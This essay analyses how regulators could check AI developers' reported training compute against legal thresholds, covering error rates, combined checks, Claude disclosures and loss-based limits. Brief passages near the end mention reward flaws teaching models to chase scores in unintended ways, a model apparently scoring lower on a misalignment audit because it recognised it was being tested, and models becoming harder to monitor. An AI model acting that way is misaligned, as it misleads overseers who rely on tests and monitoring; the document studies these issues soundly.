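Two compute thresholds are in force at the end of 2026. The European Union's is 10^25 FLOP, under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, and California's is 10^26 FLOP. A provider whose model passes the European threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, as Heim and Koessler explain. These duties have applied since August 2025.

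California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26 but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. It also has a revenue threshold, and revenue is much easier to audit than training compute. The duties to register and publish a safety framework apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

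The laws count more than pretraining compute. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes compute used for anything a developer does to improve the model before deployment, such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. California's law counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Both totals therefore include reinforcement learning compute, which none of the checks can measure.

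The Commission's guidelines allow a 30 per cent error, so a provider that reports more than 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP could have crossed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

### False alarms and missed cases

Suppose a regulator compares the compute implied by a check with the reported figure and asks for records if the gap exceeds a set limit. The regulator will ask many truthful developers for records if the limit is low, and will miss false reports if it is high.

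This example uses a check with a 90 per cent error factor of 3.2, which Li found for parameter counts estimated from recall. This is optimistic, because the factor carries over to compute only for a dense model with a known token count. Because such errors multiply, the example assumes that the logarithm of the estimate follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of the true compute. Then 5 per cent of estimates are more than 3.2 times too high, and 5 per cent are more than 3.2 times too low. A regulator that acts only when the implied compute is more than 3.2 times the reported figure will therefore falsely flag 5 per cent of truthful developers.

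If the true compute is exactly 3.2 times the reported figure, half the estimates fall below the limit, so the regulator misses half the false reports. Catching nine in ten takes a larger gap between true and reported compute, large enough that only one estimate in ten falls below the limit.

On a bell curve, 5 per cent of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, and 10 per cent lie more than 1.28 below it. For a check with error factor k, one standard deviation is ln k / 1.645, so the understatement that the regulator catches nine times in ten is

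true compute / reported compute = k × k^(1.28/1.645) ≈ k^1.78

With k = 3.2, this is 3.2 × 2.5, or about 8. For the example model, the regulator would ask for records if the implied compute exceeded 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. It would catch nine in ten understatements only if the true compute was at least 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP, almost six times the European threshold.

The table gives the chance that the regulator asks for records, given a report of 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

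| True compute (FLOP) | Error factor 1.4 | Error factor 3.2 | Error factor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 × 10^24 (the report is true) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1.0 × 10^25 (at the threshold) | 48% | 12% | 9% |
| 2.0 × 10^25 | over 99% | 42% | 27% |
| 5.0 × 10^25 | over 99% | 86% | 63% |
| 1.0 × 10^26 | over 99% | 98% | 85% |

For the example, an error factor of 5 is more realistic than 3.2, because recall gives the parameter count to within a factor of 3.2 and industry practice gives the token count to within a factor of about 3, and the two errors combine to about 5. Even a check with an error factor of 1.4 would miss half the models exactly at the threshold. Catching nine in ten of them would require an error factor of about 1.2.

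The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common false reports are. Suppose that 5 developers in 100 understate their compute eightfold. With an error factor of 3.2, the regulator catches four or five of them and wrongly flags about five truthful developers, so about half its alarms are correct. If only one developer in 100 understates compute this way, about 85 per cent of the alarms are false. The regulator could reduce the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent by acting only when its estimate is at least 5.2 times the reported figure, but it would then catch nine in ten false reports only if they understated compute by at least about 13-fold.

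These rates assume that the estimates are right on average. If the reference models are a year old, methods improve threefold a year and nobody corrects for the improvement, estimates for truthful developers will typically be three times too high. The regulator would then flag 46 per cent of truthful developers instead of 5 per cent.

Real errors can also be much larger than a bell curve would predict. The check calibrated on Llama 3.1 405B estimated DeepSeek-V3's training compute at about 55 times the reported figure. If errors followed a bell curve with an error factor of 3.2, an overestimate that large would happen less than once in 100 million checks. Unless DeepSeek's report was false, the bell curve badly underestimates how often extreme errors occur.

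### What combining checks gains

Averaging several estimates of the same model's compute reduces the error, provided that the checks don't all go wrong in the same way. Suppose that m checks each have error factor k, and that their errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. Averaging the logarithms of the estimates gives

combined error factor = k^√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

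The table uses k = 3.2. For each case, it shows the understatement the regulator would catch nine times in ten, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

| Number of checks | Error factor, unrelated errors | Understatement caught | Error factor, correlation of 0.5 | Understatement caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 7.9-fold | 3.2 | 7.9-fold |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.3-fold | 2.7 | 6.0-fold |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.8-fold | 2.5 | 5.1-fold |
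| 12 | 1.4 | 1.8-fold | 2.4 | 4.6-fold |
| No limit | 1.0 | any | 2.3 | 4.3-fold |

If the checks' errors have a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited number of checks is no better than two checks with unrelated errors. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because none of the studies behind the checks measured this correlation. But some of the errors are probably highly correlated. Better training data lowers the loss and raises the benchmark scores, so both checks would overestimate the compute of a developer with unusually good data. Refusals lower scores on both factual questions and ordinary benchmarks. The reference curves also rely on the same few open developers' reports, so an error in one developer's token counts could affect several checks at once.

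Ten more benchmarks are therefore likely to help less than a different kind of evidence. Generation speed, for example, depends on the provider's chips and software and has little to do with the quality of the training data. But speed is evidence only of the model's size, and a regulator who estimates compute from size also needs the number of training tokens. Errors in size and token count both add to the error in the compute estimate instead of averaging out. Even with downloadable weights and an exact parameter count for a dense model, if the token count is uncertain by a factor of 3, an understatement would have to be about sevenfold for the regulator to have a nine in ten chance of catching it.

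A regulator should also decide in advance how to combine the results. If it runs four independent checks, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, and acts when any one of them exceeds its limit, the overall false-alarm rate rises to 19 per cent.

### How many models are near the line?

With an error factor of 3.2, a regulator can expect to catch nine in ten developers who secretly crossed 10^25 FLOP only if those developers reported less than about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers who reported a figure between that and the threshold could too easily hide a crossing.

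Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, provide a way to estimate how many models fall in this range. They projected the total compute available for AI, assigned 30 to 40 per cent of it to training models for release, and divided that among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In those years, each tenfold range of training compute received about 8 to 13 times as much compute in total as the range below it. Since each model in the higher range also uses about ten times as much, the number of models in each range stays roughly the same.

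They expect 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. If lower tenfold ranges contain about as many models, 13 or 14 a year would fall between 1.3 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. An error factor of 5 would widen that range and raise the number to about 19. Both figures are probably too low, because the forecast uses Epoch AI's database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones.

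The relevant range for the American threshold is just below 10^26 FLOP. By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP and two had passed 10^26. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26, which puts roughly 84 between the two. The 90 per cent intervals are wide, at 103 to 306 and 45 to 148 models respectively.

Fewer models may exceed 10^26 than forecast. The forecast assumes that the largest runs keep growing with the total supply of compute, and the historical data include outsiders' estimates for closed models. Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest that it has used less compute per model than outsiders thought. Some of the models counted would also fall outside a given law, since their developers release them only in other countries.

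### Testing the checks on Claude

Anthropic's statements about its Claude models give upper limits on compute that an outsider can compare with the results of the checks. The first statement was that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model. A benchmark check would have given 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplied by 12, the increase in compute that the capabilities index implies. If Anthropic's statement is right, the check's result was too high by a factor of at least 4.3.

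Both models, however, have a pretraining loss of 0.279, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's disclosures. An outsider who had seen those figures at the time would have had no reason to think that pretraining compute had grown.

The December 2026 statement that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many much less, is a harder test. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 169.9 on Anthropic's version of the index, about 40 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet two years earlier. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gap implies about 10^30 FLOP, or 10,000 times the American threshold.

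Anthropic has not said whether Fable 5 is one of the models below 10^26. If it is, better methods and reinforcement learning would have had to cut the compute needed by about 100-fold a year to explain the score. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on LessWrong, considers a figure of 3 × 10^26, which would still require a cut of about 57-fold a year. Both rates are above Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress, which is 2- to 50-fold a year. A check that corrected for progress at the rates outsiders commonly assume would then have made a truthful report look false.

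Estimates based on size and tokens came closer but could still be too high. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which corresponds to 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter. After the disclosure, Nesov lowered these to about 450 billion and 60. By the rule of six, the two guesses give

before: 6 × (650 × 10^9) × (120 × 650 × 10^9) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

after: 6 × (450 × 10^9) × (60 × 450 × 10^9) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

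To keep the new size consistent with the price, Nesov also had to assume that Anthropic uses its chips less efficiently when serving customers. Both the old and the new assumptions are plausible. Modest changes to inputs that outsiders cannot see moved the estimate by a factor of four and across the American threshold.

None of this confirms Anthropic's statements. The company has not published a compute figure for each model or said which models are exceptions to "most". It hasn't disclosed their parameter and token counts, or how much of the compute went into reinforcement learning. It is also unclear whether the figure includes synthetic data, the training of teacher models, or earlier runs whose weights a later model inherited.

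If the statements are accurate, a developer can report its compute truthfully, stay below 10^26 and still have one of the most capable models in the world. Better checks can't solve that problem. Kaplan thinks a developer might in future even stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for the threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10^25.

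### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute thresholds as a rough first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look. Evaluations of the model would then determine which safety measures the developer needs. They thought capability and estimated risk were better guides to danger than compute, but much harder to measure early, because a model can't be tested before it exists. A developer can calculate the compute of a planned training run before it starts.

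They also counted outside verification as an advantage. Their example is a cloud company that confirms how much computing a customer used without revealing the details of the model. Unlike the checks on finished models, this verification can happen during training. Measurements of loss, recall or benchmark scores come too late to enforce a duty to notify a regulator in advance.

Sara Hooker questioned in 2024 whether training compute is a good proxy for risk, and warned that thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that this criticism did not account for the limited role they intended for thresholds. A threshold that only triggers further scrutiny can be allowed to catch some harmless models, because the evaluations will identify them as harmless.

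That reply works for harmless models above the threshold, but not for dangerous models below it, which may never get the evaluation. Heim and Koessler recognised this risk and suggested that regulators might have to lower the threshold as methods improved. They expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. Reasoning models, which improved with little extra training compute, changed it much faster, and on this point Hooker's warning has proved more accurate. Still, this is more a reason to update the threshold and add other criteria than to stop using compute as a filter. Developers can still calculate compute early, and it still makes sense to examine models with very high compute.

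### Limits on loss instead of compute

Pachocki instead proposes that each developer adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A developer would cross a limit only after its ability to understand and monitor its models reached an agreed milestone. The argument for loss is that it captures broad ability in a single number, doesn't saturate as easily as benchmarks, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz considered loss a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

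A limit on loss would also avoid converting loss into compute, the least reliable step in checking a compute report. An error of 0.01 in the loss would then stay an error of 0.01, which is about three weeks of progress at the rate Cotra and Denain report for OpenAI since February 2026.

Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for research and as an early warning, but objects to making it the main limit, partly because it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. On OpenAI's data, a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

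Another reason is that developers could raise the measured loss at almost no commercial cost, since customers don't pay for low loss. Even without deliberate cheating, a limit gives developers more reason to prefer training methods that make the measured loss look worse. They have less incentive to make a finished model score badly on a broad capability index, because they would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results.

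Kaplan is also concerned that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning. Flaws in the rewards can then teach a model to seek high scores in ways its developer didn't intend. Kaplan gives preliminary evidence that larger base models may be easier to align, from an automated audit of four Claude models post-trained at about the same time. The score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may have lowered its score.

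However, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve as well. I find the objection about reinforcement learning stronger than the safety comparison, which rests on four models from one company.

In Ivanov's study of open reasoning models, capability scores among models with the same base loss rose 52 per cent as fast as scores at the open frontier (95 per cent interval: 35 to 75 per cent). If this rough estimate also held for the leading closed models, a limit on loss could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if a limit left post-training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve.

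Kaplan would use loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved humans remain. This combination seems harder to game than a single number, but an outsider would need much more access to check it.

### Where a coarse check still helps

For models reported just below the threshold, a regulator would do better to ask for records than to rely on any of these checks. The European case involves 13 to 19 notable models a year, few enough that the regulator could plausibly ask every developer for token counts, chip-hours and a breakdown of reinforcement learning. The example model's reported figure would be enough to prompt this request, whatever its benchmark scores.

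The checks are more useful for models reported well below the threshold, because there are too many to audit each one. Suppose a developer reports 5 × 10^23 FLOP for a model that took 10^25. If the estimates are unbiased, a check with an error factor of 3.2 would catch this 20-fold understatement more than 99 per cent of the time, and one with a factor of 5 would catch it about 92 per cent of the time. A regulator could run the same benchmarks on all such models, rank them by the ratio of implied to reported compute, and audit those with the highest ratios first. Models that their developers describe as distilled or pruned would need separate treatment, because a high ratio is normal for them.

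Some audits should be random. A developer that knows how large an understatement triggers an alarm can keep its own below that size, and a ranking will tend to pick out unusually efficient developers over dishonest ones. Random audits would give the regulator a better estimate of how common false reports are, and verified compute figures for recalibrating the checks.

Outsiders can't test unreleased models. Anthropic's charts include three such models from August to November 2026, and the latest scores 186.3 on the company's index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. But Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded evaluators, independent testers with access similar to that of staff. If that access included training records, the evaluators could count the training tokens directly instead of inferring the number from the finished model.
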